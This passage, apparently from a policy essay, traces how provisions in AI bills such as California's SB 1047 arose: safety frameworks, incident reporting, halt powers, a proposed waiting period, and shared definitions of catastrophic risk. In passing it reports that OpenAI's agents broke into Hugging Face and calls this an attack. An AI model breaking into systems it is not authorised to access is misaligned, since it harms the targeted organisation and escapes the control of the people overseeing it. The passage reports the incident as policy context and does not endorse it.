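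The origins of individual provisions are easier to trace, by checking whether an idea appeared before or after the answer that supposedly inspired it. The duty to publish a safety framework is the provision most likely to have been influenced by company answers, because developers had published safety policies at Britain's request a few months before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

SB 1047 included a duty to report incidents two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the idea came from neither the break-in nor the company's later answers. The break-in made the duty difficult to oppose. OpenAI had fought SB 1047, but by October 2026 it was accepting compulsory reporting in London and Sydney. The power to halt a model also existed on paper by 2024, and de Zoete's evidence showed MPs that AISI lacked it.

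The proposal for a waiting period came from a company. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports the two reasons Amodei gave in September for changing his mind: the growing use of AI to build its successors and the attack by OpenAI's agents. Neither was a question from a legislator. The elections didn't prompt the proposal either, since he had called for limits on the pace of progress two months before them, but they improved its chances of being considered.

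Companies can also borrow wording from laws. Anthropic's draft defined catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage figures as California's law. A company that has to comply with a state's definition has good reason to ask Congress for the same one, so the first legislature to pass a law has more influence than its size would suggest.

Companies' answers seem to have had their clearest effect on bills that legislators were already writing, and in California that often meant removing provisions. This makes the period between a draft and a vote more important than the publicized hearing. Bullock proposed that legislators write the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the text. A committee could ask every large developer the same question about each clause, and publish the replies and any amendments they request before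 members vote.
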